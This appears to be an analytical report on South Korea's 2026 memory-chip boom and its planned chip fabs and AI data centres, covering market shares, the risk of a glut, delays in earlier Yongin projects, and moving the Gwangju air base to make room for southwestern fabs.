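SK Hynix lost share even though its sales quadrupled from a year earlier. One reason is that it had sold more of its output on long contracts, so its prices rose more slowly than its rivals' in the spring, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*. It regained some share in the third quarter, when its sales grew by 43% from the previous quarter and Samsung's by 19%. The prices it charged North American cloud companies had risen sharply.

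SK Hynix, which supplies Nvidia, dominated the HBM3E generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Customers have responded well to Samsung's version of the next generation, HBM4, and Counterpoint expects Samsung to regain first place in HBM in 2027, as 박 (2026) reports in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Samsung can also offer to make a customer's processor, supply the HBM and package the two together, but it has yet to match TSMC's record of doing this reliably in large volumes.

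By October Samsung had agreed its HBM volumes for 2027, and customers were asking for more. Counterpoint describes buyers as caring more about getting any supply at all than about price. In such a market the first company to open a plant wins the orders, which probably explains much of the hurry to build in Chungcheong and Yongin.

Profits are unusually high across the memory-chip industry. CXMT reported a gross margin of 89.5% for the third quarter, so its production costs were about a tenth of its sales. Counterpoint expected the main memory makers to set another profit record in the fourth quarter. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix together held more than 329 trillion won in cash in early November, according to Edaily.

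CXMT is the competitor to watch for the 2030s. Counterpoint thinks its market share could slip in the short run as rivals ship more HBM4, and its share fell from 10% to 9% between the second and third quarters of 2026. But its margins give it the money to expand. The Korean plan depends on the server market, and TrendForce reports that CXMT's sales for servers have passed its sales for mobile devices for the first time.

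### The November ground-breaking and the 392 trillion won

On 12 November President Lee and Samsung's chairman attended a ground-breaking ceremony for line 5 at Samsung's Onyang campus in Asan. The plant will stack, bond and test HBM in about 31,000 square metres of cleanroom. *Samsung Electronics breaks ground on new HBM packaging facility in Asan* (Lee, 2026) reports that Samsung will spend 6 trillion won on the building and 40 trillion won on equipment, which it will install in stages. Samsung now aims for production in June 2028. In July it had aimed for 2029, according to the headline of Wang (2026), *Samsung to break ground on Onyang HBM expansion in October*.

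The Electronic Times counted three Samsung projects as breaking ground on 12 November. Besides Onyang, they were almost certainly a display plant in Asan and a plant in Sejong for package substrates, the small boards on which AI processors sit. Samsung Display is spending 5.9 trillion won on the Asan plant, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics is spending 4.27 trillion won to expand substrate production in Sejong. Work had already begun at Onyang in September and on the other two plants in October, according to *이재용 "온양, 최첨단 HBM 거점으로"…공장 가동 1년 앞당긴다* (박, 2026).

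Onyang started early partly because the city of Asan processed the factory approval and building permit in parallel. It finished both on 26 August, taking three months instead of the usual ten or so (정, 2026, *삼성 113조 아산 투자 첫발…온양에 HBM 패키징 5라인*). But Samsung was extending a campus it already owned, so approvals in the southwest may take longer.

The 392 trillion won is the regional total for Chungcheong, including data centres and medicines. A subheading in the Electronic Times put it next to "three projects", which reads as if the three would cost that much. They come to about 56 trillion won, or 14% of the total, even with all of Onyang's future equipment. HBM and packaging plants account for only 76 trillion won of the total, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung, SK hynix to build HBM packaging fabs in Chungcheong region* (2026), while M17 takes 80 trillion and Samsung's displays, substrates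 and batteries 84 trillion. The 76 trillion is slightly below the corresponding June figure of 81 trillion. The total rose because the industry ministry added other industries, while the HBM plants cost about the same as before.

President Lee used the 392 trillion won figure in the same regional sense at a meeting after the ceremony. According to 문 (2026), in *李 "충청권 메가프로젝트, 112개 기업 23.6조 원 추가 투자*, he said that another 112 companies would add 23.6 trillion won and that six of the eight main investors had started investing in earnest. Companies can start investing before they start construction. In his speech at the ceremony, the president said that SK Hynix's memory and packaging plants in Cheongju, along with a data centre and a medicine plant, were still preparing to break ground.

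### Could the boom end in a glut?

Memory makers have overbuilt many times because they all order new fabs when prices are high, and the fabs then open together years later. Running a fab costs little compared with building and equipping it, so its owner keeps producing even when prices collapse.

Two large memory-chip makers filed for insolvency during downturns, Qimonda of Germany in 2009 and Elpida of Japan in 2012. World DRAM revenue fell by more than a third in 2019. In 2023 Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won and SK Hynix nearly 8 trillion. Like the current boom, the one before the 2019 fall came largely from cloud companies building data centres, according to TelecomLead's *AI Boom to Drive Memory Market to $551.6 bn by 2026*, though TrendForce considers the current boom significantly different.

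Much of the present boom comes from higher prices. According to Counterpoint, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly five times its level a year earlier, while the amount of memory shipped rose only about 4%. If the 4% is also a yearly figure, as it seems to be, the average price rose from about $0.42 to $1.90 per gigabit in twelve months. The industry was profitable at the old price, and a return to it would be a 78% drop.

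Demand for memory chips remains strong. Gartner (2026) expects memory revenue to rise from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026 and $1,076 billion in 2027. SK Hynix forecasts that yearly investment in AI data centres will grow about sevenfold between 2025 and 2030, to nearly $3.4 trillion.

But buyers are under strain. According to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), memory accounts for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will account for 68% in 2027, while their total spending rises by 50%. These figures imply that the companies would more than double their memory spending and spend about 9% less on everything else, including processors and buildings. That looks hard to sustain, because data centres also need processors and high prices give buyers a strong reason to use less memory. PC and phone makers are already struggling to pay more, and TrendForce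 expects DRAM contract prices, including HBM, to rise by 15 to 20% in the fourth quarter. In the first quarter it had forecast a rise of 80 to 85%.

The southwestern fabs would probably open in 2031 at the earliest, after the period for which either supplier has forecast a memory shortage. Samsung expects the shortage to last through 2028. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in August that it would run to the end of 2030, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of* (2026). Onyang line 5, M17, Y2 and Samsung's first Yongin fab are scheduled to open earlier, between June 2028 and the end of 2029, and rivals are expanding too.

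The companies are using long contracts and staged building to limit their risk. North American cloud companies have negotiated supply deals that run for several years, and Counterpoint expects these to support prices. SK Hynix plans to put up each factory first, then add cleanrooms and equipment as customers order. The money at risk early on is 13% of the total at Onyang, about a quarter at M15X and M17, and roughly a fifth at Y1 if the four Yongin fabs cost the same. At those rates, the first stage of a 200 trillion won fab in the southwest would cost 25 to 55 trillion won.

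Kwak also predicted that the next downturn would look nothing like earlier ones. He may be right, but people in the industry tend to say this near the top of a boom, and his prediction is weaker evidence than the two answers.

### A price fall at a half-built fab

A hypothetical southwestern fab would cost 200 trillion won, or about $130 billion at June's exchange rate. It would produce 40 billion gigabits a year, about a tenth of current world shipments, for five years. Running it would cost $0.20 per gigabit, which is what CXMT's margin would imply at the average market price. After spending half the money, $65 billion, the company would have to decide whether to spend the rest.

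At $1.90 per gigabit, the fab earns $1.70 per gigabit, or $68 billion a year. The company discounts future earnings at a rate of 10% a year, so five years of earnings are worth 3.79 times one year's, or $258 billion. The table repeats the calculation for two lower prices, in billions of dollars. The example leaves out taxes and the time it takes to finish the fab.

| Price per gigabit | Value of five years' earnings | Gain or loss on the whole fab | Gain or loss from finishing it |
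|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 (autumn 2026) | 258 | +128 | +193 |
| $0.95 (half) | 114 | −16 | +49 |
| $0.42 (autumn 2025, estimated) | 33 | −97 | −32 |

If the price halves, the fab loses money overall, but the company should still finish it because it can't recover the first $65 billion. The whole project breaks even at about $1.06 per gigabit, while finishing the second half is worthwhile down to about $0.63. Between those prices, companies finish fabs they regret starting, and the extra output pushes prices down further.

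Building in stages does help. If the company had spent only a quarter of the money when prices fell, it would stop building at a price of about $0.84 instead of $0.63. At $0.42 it would abandon the fab and lose about $32 billion, half the loss on a half-built one. The region would be left with an empty building, and the state with power lines and water pipes that nobody needs yet.

Contracts could help even more. If customers had agreed to buy half the output at $1.90 for all five years, the average price would be $1.16 even with the other half selling at $0.42, and the fab would just about pay for itself. Current contracts probably don't guarantee sellers such a price. TrendForce reports that long contracts with a price ceiling, which protects the buyer, cover about half of purchases, but it doesn't mention a floor to protect the seller. A contract signed in 2026 would also have to last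 well into the 2030s to cover a southwestern fab.

The result depends heavily on how much the fab produces. If it produced half as much, 20 billion gigabits a year, it would have to sell at about $1.91 per gigabit to break even, so the record prices of autumn 2026 would have to last into the late 2030s.

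## How earlier Korean chip pledges were carried out

Between 2019 and early 2026, Korean governments and companies announced at least seven large chip investment plans. So far the companies seem to have spent about as much as they promised, but new factory sites have been slow to develop. SK Hynix's first fab in Yongin is set to open about three years later than the company planned in 2019.

| Pledge | Trillion won | Period | Built or spent by late 2026 |
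|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix's Yongin cluster, February 2019 | 120, now 600 | First production planned for 2024 | First fab under construction, none open |
| National semiconductor strategy, May 2021 | 510 | 2021–2030 | Spending probably on pace; M15X opened in Cheongju |
| Yongin national complex for Samsung, March 2023 | 300, now 360 | To 2042, now 2040 | No fab; land purchase unfinished |
| Capital-region cluster, January 2024 | 622 | To 2047 | Mostly the two Yongin sites above |
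| Samsung, November 2025 | 450 | Five years | Work resumed on a fifth fab in Pyeongtaek |
| SK, November 2025 | 128 | To 2028 | Board approval of 54.3 for two more fabs |
| Ten conglomerates, February 2026 | 270 | Five years | No public breakdown by plant |

The 2021 strategy is the easiest to check because it included a figure for its first five years. President Moon Jae-in's government said that 153 companies would invest more than 510 trillion won by 2030 (Kim and Kim, *South Korea joins global chipmaking race with $450 billion spending plan*, 2021). Of this, 238.2 trillion was for 2021 to 2025 (Kwon, *US to Block 'Semiconductor Rise'*), or 47.6 trillion a year. Samsung's chip division alone spent 46.3 trillion won in 2024 (Samsung Electronics, *Announcement of Capex Result for FY 2024*, 2025) and 47.5 trillion in 2025 (Samsung Electronics, *FY 2025 CAPEX Results*, 2026). These figures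 cover only two of the five years and include plants abroad, such as the one Samsung is building in Texas. But with SK Hynix's spending added, the industry probably met or exceeded the promised rate.

This is weak evidence of whether the companies will keep a harder promise, since the strategy's targets were roughly what they would have spent anyway. Samsung's June 2026 plan is harder to carry out because it calls for average yearly spending in Korea of about three times the 52.7 trillion won the company spent worldwide in 2025.

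The pledges can't be added together because they include many of the same plants. Samsung promised 133 trillion won in 2019 and 171 trillion in 2021, and The Korea Times reported that only 38 trillion of the later figure was new. The two Yongin sites account for about 480 trillion of the 622 trillion won in the 2024 plan.

Some pledges have also grown without adding factories. SK Hynix's first Yongin fab will cost about 150 trillion won with equipment, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix invests $15.1B to build first fab plant*. That is more than the company expected in 2019 to pay for the whole cluster. The budget for Samsung's Yongin complex also looks out of date. 박 (2026), in *용인 과학축제에 펼쳐진 '반도체 도시'…삼성전자 팹 2029년 가동*, puts it at about 360 trillion won, or 60 trillion for each of the six fabs, while the June plan budgets 200 trillion for each fab in the southwest.

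### SK Hynix's cluster in Yongin

Yongin has two chip sites, both in Cheoin District. SK Hynix is building on its own site, a general industrial complex in Wonsam. Samsung will build in a national industrial complex that the Korea Land & Housing Corporation (LH), a state developer, is preparing.

SK Hynix announced its cluster in February 2019. The original goal was to begin construction by 2021 and production in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yongin SK Semiconductor Complex to Begin Construction Next Month*. The industry ministry approved the plan for the complex in March 2021, after difficulties with land, water, power lines and the environmental review, but disputes over payment for the land continued.

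Water caused the best-documented delay. The cluster needed 265,000 tons a day from the Namhan River, and the pipeline required a permit from the city of Yeoju. SK Hynix applied in May 2021, but Yeoju objected and wanted something in return for the water, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Secures Water Supply for Yongin Cluster... Construction Gains Momentum*.

SK Hynix began preparing the site in April 2022 but had to postpone the ground-breaking ceremony planned for July. In August the industry ministry set up a task force with Yeoju, SK Hynix and other ministries. Yeoju completed the permits on 17 November, 18 months after the application. Under the settlement Lee describes in *Yongin Semiconductor Complex 'Permit Risk' Resolved*, the government would consider allowing larger factories in the capital region if they discharged no wastewater, and SK Hynix would look at ways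 to promote Yeoju's rice. The ministry then still expected the cluster to be finished in 2027.

Preparing the site took until early 2025. The government stepped in again in 2024 to help with land and water, according to Tsai and Ke. That year it also announced 26 trillion won for chip research, training and infrastructure, partly to speed up Yongin, according to Argus Media. SK Hynix broke ground on its first fab there in February 2025. The first cleanroom is due in February 2027, eight years after the project was announced.

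### The national complex for Samsung

The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, and Transport (2023) announced Samsung's site in March 2023, with five fabs and 300 trillion won of private investment planned by 2042. The government approved the plan 21 months later, in December 2024. *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks* (Ko, 2026) reports that this was two years and nine months faster than the average for a national complex, according to the Korea Land and Housing Corporation (LH).

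The location remained in dispute after approval. In January 2026, the industry ministry rejected calls to move the cluster (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Industry Ministry backs Yongin for world's largest chip cluster, snubs relocation push*, 2026).

LH began compensating landowners at the end of December 2025. By September 2026 it had taken 99% of the private land through its compensation procedures but had bought only 43% by agreement, according to NewsTomato's *LH, 용인 반도체 국가산단 부지 조성공사 10월 착공* (2026). The other owners had asked for adjudication, in which a government panel sets the price. At a rally in late September, the Korea Federation for Environmental Movement claimed that more than half of the landowners had refused LH's offers. LH disputed this, but Ko quotes an LH manager as saying that 43% had agreed and the rest had rejected the offers, which suggests the group was about right.

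Refusals are more likely to delay the complex than to stop it, because Korean law lets LH take the land once the panel has set a price and LH has paid it. LH planned to finish compensation by the end of 2026.

In September, LH planned to start felling trees, removing buildings and surveying for buried relics. On 30 September it chose a consortium led by the builder Daewoo E&C to prepare the first zone, which includes the site of Samsung's first fab. The winning bid was 868.6 billion won, and LH scheduled the main site work for October. 최 (2026), in *[르포] 반도체 공장 6기 들어설 용인 국가산단…산 깎고 논 메우며 '첫발'*, viewed the area from a fourteenth-floor roof around then and thought it looked more like farmland than a huge building site. It is unclear whether the main work began on schedule. 임 reported that when the land minister, Hong Ji-sun, visited on 26 November, the message was still that the infrastructure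 for the first fab must be ready on time.

| Stage | SK Hynix's cluster | Samsung's national complex |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to approval of the plan | 2.1 years (February 2019 to March 2021) | 1.8 years (March 2023 to December 2024) |
| Approval to site work | 1.1 years (to April 2022) | 1.8 years (to October 2026, scheduled) |
| Site work to construction of the first fab | 2.8 years (to February 2025) | 1.2 to 2.2 years (to 2028, target) |
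| Construction to opening | 2.0 years (to February 2027, due) | 0.8 to 1.8 years (to October 2029, target) |
| Total | 8.0 years | 6.6 years |

The national complex has not moved faster than SK Hynix's cluster so far. Even if site work began in October, it took 3.6 years to reach that stage, compared with 3.2 years for the cluster. Quicker approval saved a few months, but a longer wait afterward offset them. Any overall time saving would have to come from later stages.

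The schedule for the last stage looks especially tight. Even if Samsung starts building in January 2028, it would have about 21 months to open the fab in October 2029. SK Hynix allows 23 months just to reach the first cleanroom at Y2, its second Yongin fab.

The government also says it has moved completion of the whole national complex forward by seven years, from 2047 to 2040. But the 2047 date came from a later schedule, and the new date is only two years earlier than the 2042 date announced in March 2023, although the complex will now have six fabs instead of five.

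### What the state, the neighbours and the companies delayed

Several problems overlapped, so not every month of delay can be assigned to one cause. For example, Yeoju held up the water permit for 18 months, but SK Hynix had started work on the site before the city relented. The dispute probably delayed the project by less than 18 months.

The state took about two years to approve the plans at each site, including the environmental reviews. It was also slow to pass legislation. It promised a Semiconductor Special Act in its 2021 strategy, but the act was not due to take effect until August 2026, though a broader law on strategic industries already existed by late 2022.

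Neighbouring towns had less formal power over the projects but could still block the pipes and power lines. Residents of Anseong were still opposing the discharge of wastewater from SK Hynix's cluster in June 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and SK Accelerate 'Honam Semiconductor Investment'*. An industry insider quoted in the article said a single transmission tower for Samsung's Pyeongtaek campus took nearly ten years to put up. The campus's first production line opened in 2017, a little over six years after the December 2010 land agreement, so Samsung evidently did not need to wait for every power line.

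The clearest delay by a company was also at Pyeongtaek. After heavy losses on chips in 2023, Samsung paused work on its fifth fab there, P5, in early 2024 and put off parts of the fourth. In November 2025, when it made its 450 trillion won pledge, it decided to resume work on P5 and aimed to open the fab in 2028. Faster permits would not have prevented the delay, because Samsung already had the land and had stopped for commercial reasons.

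The pause barely showed in Samsung's yearly spending. The company's total investment fell from 53.6 trillion won in 2024 to 52.7 trillion in 2025, which was still 5.3 trillion more than it had planned, according to a report cited by TrendForce. Samsung said the chip spending went to more advanced processes and upgrades of existing lines. A company can therefore meet a spending target without finishing a promised fab, so progress on individual fabs is a better test of the June plan than annual totals.

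The 2023 slump probably did not delay SK Hynix much at Yongin. The site was not ready for a fab until 2025, and demand had recovered by then.

### Applying the record to the southwest

*Tight timeline puts southwestern chip cluster plan at risk* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government and the city of Gwangju want mass production in the southwest by 2030. The timelines of the three earlier sites all point to a later date. Counting from June 2026, the 6.6 years planned for the national complex would end in early 2033, and the eight years at SK Hynix's cluster would end in mid-2034. Pyeongtaek's pace would give 2032 or 2033, which is optimistic because the count there starts from a land agreement.

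The government argues that faster procedures will shorten preparation. Vice Industry Minister Moon Shin-hak said in July that it had taken seven to nine years just to secure land for the Yongin national complex, and that the government aimed to prepare the southwestern site in two to three. His Yongin figure does not fit the dates, because the complex had been announced only about three years and four months earlier and LH had already been buying land for six months. Seven to nine years is closer to the whole time from announcement to production. Compared more fairly with the five to six years from announcement to the start of construction on the first fab, the government's target would cut preparation time roughly in half.

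Part of that looks achievable. *LH, 호남권 반도체산단 설계 착수⋯내년 중순 승인 목표* (나, 2026) reports that LH wants approval for the southwestern complex by mid-2027, about a year after the announcement. That would save 9 to 13 months compared with the two Yongin sites. But most of the preparation time at Yongin came after approval, while the developers bought and levelled the land and arranged utilities. To meet the 2030 date, the government would have to shorten those stages too.

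The memory shortage is the best reason to expect this plan to be carried out differently, though it mainly favours sites that can open soon. A company may also stop building when the market falls, even at a site it already uses, as happened with P5.

The record is also limited to three sites, all in Gyeonggi, and Samsung and SK Hynix had both wanted to keep expanding in Yongin before the government turned to the southwest. In March 2023, companies planned to invest 60 trillion won in high-tech industries outside the capital region over ten years, less than a tenth of the planned cost of the southwestern fabs alone. No earlier project outside the capital region was as large as these fabs. As of 30 November 2026, the two companies were still preparing to sign nonbinding agreements for the Gwangju site, according to *Chipmakers set to sign agreements for Gwangju facilities amid US tariff pressure*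 (Nam, 2026).

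## Securing land and permits in the southwest

Samsung and SK Hynix are to build their southwestern fabs on the site of Gwangju Airport, which the air force still uses to train pilots. The government wants the fabs to produce chips by 2030, but it first has to move the aircraft elsewhere. In mid-November the Electronic Times called this relocation the biggest uncertainty facing the southwestern project.

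### Why the southwest

The government's first reason for choosing the southwest is that it considers the capital region full. *South Korea bets on southwest semiconductor cluster, but key hurdles remain* (Fan, 2026) adds two more reasons, demand for AI chips and pressure for balanced regional development. President Lee seems to care most about regional balance. At a progress meeting on 10 August, he said the ultimate goal was to spread growth across the country and make the regions centres of future industry (The Korea Times, *Lee urges earliest possible implementation of AI-related investment projects*, 2026).

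Kang Hoon-sik, the president's chief of staff, said in June that Korea had to expand ahead of demand or lose market share to rivals such as Micron, according to Caixin Global. That is a reason to build more fabs, but it applies equally to Yongin and Gwangju. A better reason to choose a distant site is that a single blackout, drought or attack could then not stop most of the country's memory output. But this would be true only once the southwest made a large share of the chips, which is many years away.

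The companies initially wanted to concentrate their new fabs in Yongin. Nam reports that suppliers are already there and that it is much easier to move workers there. By 6 July the companies had accepted Gwangju, and Kang said they considered the airport the most suitable site on the shortlist. He was comparing only sites within the southwest, so his remark does not show whether the companies would have chosen the region themselves.

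Opposition lawmakers have pressed the government on that point, and Gyeonggi's governor has objected to rules that favour other regions. The strongest evidence of a political motive comes from Park Sun-won, a lawmaker in the president's own Democratic Party. On 18 July, after thanking the people of Gwangju for their sacrifices for democracy, he told party members there that the president had long considered how to repay the city and South Jeolla. Park said the president first thought of data centres, but judged that they would bring too few jobs and chose chips instead. Park was campaigning for a seat on the party's leadership council, so he had a reason to play up the president's generosity.

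Kang responds to such suspicions by saying that the investments come from a change in chip demand, not from pressure by officials. This explains why the companies are expanding, but not why they are doing so in Gwangju. Both sides may be partly right. The government offered land, power and water in the southwest and reserved its support for clusters outside the capital region. The companies picked the best site on offer.

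Politics probably shaped the deadline more than the location. President Lee took office in June 2025 for a single five-year term, and Kang said the government aimed to complete the fabs before it ends. He cited Kumamoto Prefecture in Japan, where the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC opened a plant in February 2024, less than two years after starting construction. However, TSMC did not have to wait for an air base to move. Industry officials told Nam that the 2030 target assumes no delays at any step, and they want the government to be more flexible about its political timetable.

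### A flat site with one owner

The airport has about 8.3 square kilometres of land, which the government considers enough for everything both companies plan in the southwest. The ground is already level. Lee (2026), in *Gwangju Airport site chosen for southwestern chip hub*, says the location should help with recruitment because it is close to central Gwangju and a KTX high-speed rail station.

The state also owns the land, so it avoids most of the bargaining with landowners that LH has faced at Samsung's complex in Yongin. This is the best argument for the site. But the site has an airfield that the Korean air force and domestic airlines use, and that the US military can use in an emergency.

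### The base's new home in Muan

 The relocation had been stuck for over ten years before anyone proposed fabs on the site, because no neighbouring municipality would take the base. It began to move in April 2026, when the defence ministry made Muan, a rural county west of Gwangju, the preliminary candidate. The law then requires several more steps, which Seoul Shinmun set out in August:

1. A committee at the defence ministry names the candidate site. It chose the Mangun area of Muan on 28 August, about a month later than officials had planned in The Korea Times' *Relocation of Gwangju military airport speeds up for chip cluster* (2026).
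2. The authorities draw up a support plan for the area around the new base.
3. Residents of Muan vote.
4. The county decides whether to apply to host the base.
5. The defence ministry makes the final decision.

Officials first expected the Muan residents' vote on the military airport around October, then in November. On 4 November Kang Gwang-seok, a councillor in the newly merged city of Gwangju and South Jeolla, warned that it might fall through because opinion in Muan was so unfavourable. He blamed the city for leaving the talks to deputies and called on the mayor to hold town-hall meetings himself, according to 서 (2026), in *강광석 의원 “군공항 후보지 무안, 11월 주민투표 무산 위기”*.

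The support plan was the immediate cause of the delay. Muan had set three conditions: Gwangju's civilian flights must first move to Muan International Airport, the county must receive about 1 trillion won, and the state must offer a major incentive such as a national industrial complex. County governor Kim San welcomed the fabs in August and promised to join the talks, but kept the conditions.

Muan wanted a noise buffer of about 3.3 square kilometres around the base, with solar panels on it, but the defence ministry reportedly disagreed. The two sides were also still discussing roads, a new residential district and a national energy-storage complex. 서 reported on 1 November that 640 billion of the 1 trillion won depended on an amendment to the military airport relocation law, which was still before the National Assembly. The final choice of site could therefore slip into 2027.

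On 1 December the merged city and Muan signed an agreement to move domestic flights by the end of 2027, provide 1 trillion won for residents and create the industrial complex. Edaily reported that this removed a major obstacle. The agreement gives local groups the written promises they had wanted before a vote, which Muan had not yet held. On 4 December Kim Min-seok, the Democratic Party's leader, said his party would support steps including the vote, the master plan for the base and the designation of the industrial complex.

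The agreement also offers nothing specific to Muan's neighbours. Residents of Sinan County had already called a rally of about 500 people for 27 October, complaining that officials had chosen the site without sharing the noise studies with them (김, 2026, *‘광주 군공항 후보지 인접’ 신안군 주민들, 27일 총궐기… “소음 피해 공개하라*). In November a coalition from Mokpo, Muan, Sinan and Hampyeong demanded that the government halt the procedure until it consulted them. On 4 December Mokpo's mayor and city council asked for a place in the negotiations and for the environmental assessment to cover damage to their city.

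Mokpo and Sinan residents do not vote in Muan, so their formal power is limited. Yeoju also had limited formal power when SK Hynix wanted water for Yongin, but the city held up a permit for 18 months. Mokpo and Sinan have no known comparable permit to withhold, but they can lobby the National Assembly over the relocation law and contest the noise and environmental studies.

### Emptying Gwangju before Muan is ready

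The 2030 target could no longer be met if the fabs had to wait for a finished air base in Muan, so the government plans to move the aircraft twice. On 10 August, President Lee told the defence ministry to spread the base's functions temporarily among other military airports by mid-2028. According to *광주 군공항 이전·반도체 산단 병행 추진…2029년 팹 1차 완공* (장, 2026), developers would start on the ammunition depot's land, which the state expects to free first, and complete the first stage of a fab in 2029.

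On 29 September the president called mid-2028 too late and ordered the ministry to look for an earlier date. A week later Song Young-gil, a lawmaker, co-hosted a forum on how to find one. Choi Young-tae, a retired professor and former air force officer, doubted the plan to use three temporary sites. He questioned the safety of makeshift hangars and pilots' quarters and expected nearby residents to object. He proposed expanding Muan's existing airport in stages instead. Tak Young-hwan, who heads a policy institute, suggested that the air force share Muan's runway early and add hangars, maintenance buildings and housing later.

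Moving the aircraft to Muan from the start would save the cost of temporary facilities at three other bases, but it would make the fabs depend directly on the vote in Muan. The vote still matters indirectly under the temporary plan, because towns near the three bases have more reason to resist if the aircraft have no permanent base to move to.

Either plan has to involve the United States. Gwangju is one of five Korean air bases set aside for American aircraft in an emergency, though no US operational units are stationed there in peacetime. Park (2026) reports in *Gwangju Airport semiconductor hub plan risks new Korea-US friction* that the two governments would probably have to formally transfer that role to another base. They had begun talks by July. US Forces Korea declined to comment on the plan, while the US Seventh Air Force said it had "important military interests" at Gwangju. It is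 unclear how far the talks had progressed by December.

Military analysts disagree about how hard the move would be. Kim Yeoul-soo of the Korea Institute for Military Affairs considers it technically feasible and sees the host community as the main obstacle. Yang Uk of the Asan Institute for Policy Studies said that moving the unit within two or three years without a prepared replacement could be "a very rash decision", because North Korea's plans emphasise attacks on air bases. Mid-2028 is two years after the announcement, and the president wants to go faster.

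Civilian flights are to move on a separate timetable, which depends on an extension of the KTX railway to Muan. The extension is due in December 2027, the same month as the deadline in the new agreement. Muan's airport, closed since the Jeju Air crash of December 2024, also has to reopen, and this was still under discussion in August 2026.

After the last flight, the state has to remove the runways and buildings and test the soil. Military aircraft have used the site since 1964, so some contamination with fuel or solvents is likely. Level ground will shorten the earthworks, but a difficult clean-up could offset much of the time saved.

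### The critical path to 2030

Under Gwangju's published timetable, construction would start as early as the end of 2026, power and water would be in place by 2028, and mass production would follow by 2030. Any construction in 2026 can only be preparatory work, because LH does not expect approval for the industrial complex until mid-2027.

The later dates are consistent with SK Hynix's schedules for its other fabs. The company allows 23 months from the start of construction to the first cleanroom at Y2, and its target for M15X allowed about ten months from the first cleanroom to mass production. At that pace, a fab begun in January 2028 would have its first cleanroom in December 2029 and start mass production in October 2030, which fits both the August roadmap and the 2030 target.

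Construction cannot start on the main airfield in January 2028 because the aircraft are due to stay until mid-2028. The 2030 target therefore depends on the ammunition depot. The military must empty the depot by late 2027, and the land must be large enough for a fab and safe to build on while aircraft still fly nearby. Otherwise, the first fab must wait for the main airfield, where construction could begin in January 2029 and production in October 2031 if demolition and clean-up took only six months.

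The table shows how a one-year slip at each step would change those two production dates, if everything else went to plan.

| Step | Planned date | State in early December 2026 | First fab, on depot land (October 2030) | Fabs on the main airfield (October 2031) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muan's vote | October 2026 | Not yet held | No direct delay | No direct delay |
| Approval of the industrial complex | Mid-2027 | LH working on the design | 6 months | No delay |
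| Depot land ready | End of 2027 (inferred) | Unclear | 12 months | No delay |
| Civilian flights leave | End of 2027 | City and county agreed on the date | No delay | 6 months |
| US agreement | None published | Talks under way since July | No direct delay | Up to 12 months |
| Military aircraft leave | Mid-2028 | President wants an earlier date | No delay | 12 months |
| Power and water | End of 2028 | In preparation | About 1 month | No delay |
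| Fab construction | From January 2028 (inferred) | Not begun | 12 months | 12 months |

Delays to steps that run in parallel do not add together. The military aircraft and the civilian flights would move out over the same period, so if both left a year late, the main airfield would be delayed by 12 months. But a one-year delay in securing land followed by a one-year delay in construction would delay the project by two years.

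By the same calculation, the president would gain only six months by getting the air force to leave a year early, in mid-2027. Airliners would still be using the runway until the end of that year, so production on the main airfield would begin in April 2031. To gain more, the government would have to speed up the railway to Muan or persuade the county to accept the flights before the line opens.

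Producing chips before President Lee's term ends in June 2030 would be harder still. If the first fab went up as fast as M15X, which took 18 months to reach its first cleanroom, production could begin in May 2030. But M15X was a much smaller project on a prepared site in a city where SK Hynix already made chips.

### New laws and faster permits

In July the government said it aimed to pass two laws for the chip projects by the end of 2026, Financial News reported. The first, the Mega-Zone Act, would give companies that invest in chips what the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, called "the highest level of regulatory exceptions". He also promised a package of tax incentives, investment promotion and infrastructure. The second law would change the Semiconductor Special Act from a framework for supporting the whole industry into a law for carrying out particular national projects.

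It is unclear whether the National Assembly had passed either bill by early December. Their value to Gwangju depends on which rules they relax. Faster approval of the complex would protect the 2030 date, but approval could slip by about six months without delaying the first fab, while any delay in securing the depot land would push it back. Exemptions from environmental reviews or public hearings could save time in theory but give Mokpo and Sinan more reason to object. The amendment to the relocation law may matter more in the short run, since most of Muan's money depends on it.

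Officials can speed up some permits without a new law. On 10 August President Lee told them to run all the administrative steps for the megaprojects in parallel, as the city of Asan did for Samsung's Onyang plant. This works best when one authority controls the permits, but in Gwangju the steps involve the defence ministry, the land developer, Muan County and the US government.

That is partly why the president put an overseer in his own office and chairs progress meetings himself. He can settle disputes between ministries, such as how much land the defence ministry gives up for Muan's noise buffer, and he can send a plan back, as he did with the mid-2028 date, but he cannot decide the vote in Muan or the American position. Kang had described the meetings as monthly, but the August and September meetings were seven weeks apart.

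The government's November target of opening new fabs at least two years early, which Wang reported, does not change any rules by itself. It is also hard to apply to Gwangju, because neither company has published a schedule for its fabs there. If the Gwangju fabs took two years less than the two Yongin sites, the first production in the southwest would start between early 2031 and mid-2032.

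## Building 18.4 gigawatts of data centres

The data centres can start sooner than the southwestern fabs because they don't have to wait for an air base to move. On 28 November 2026 GS Group began building a 2.4-gigawatt centre in Donghae, on the east coast. It was the first gigawatt-scale centre in the plan to start construction, according to *AI 데이터센터 메가프로젝트 시동… GS, 1.2GW 동해센터 첫삽* (박, 2026). Only 100 megawatts had building and power permits by then, and GS had not named a customer.

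### What the target includes

The government wants 8.4 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] AI 데이터센터 국가전략사업화 시동…인프라 생태계 전방위 육성*, breaks the first phase down by company: 5 gigawatts from SK at Ulsan and other regional sites, 2.4 from GS in Donghae and 1 from Naver in Sejong and elsewhere. SK is to expand from 5 to 15 gigawatts in the second phase.

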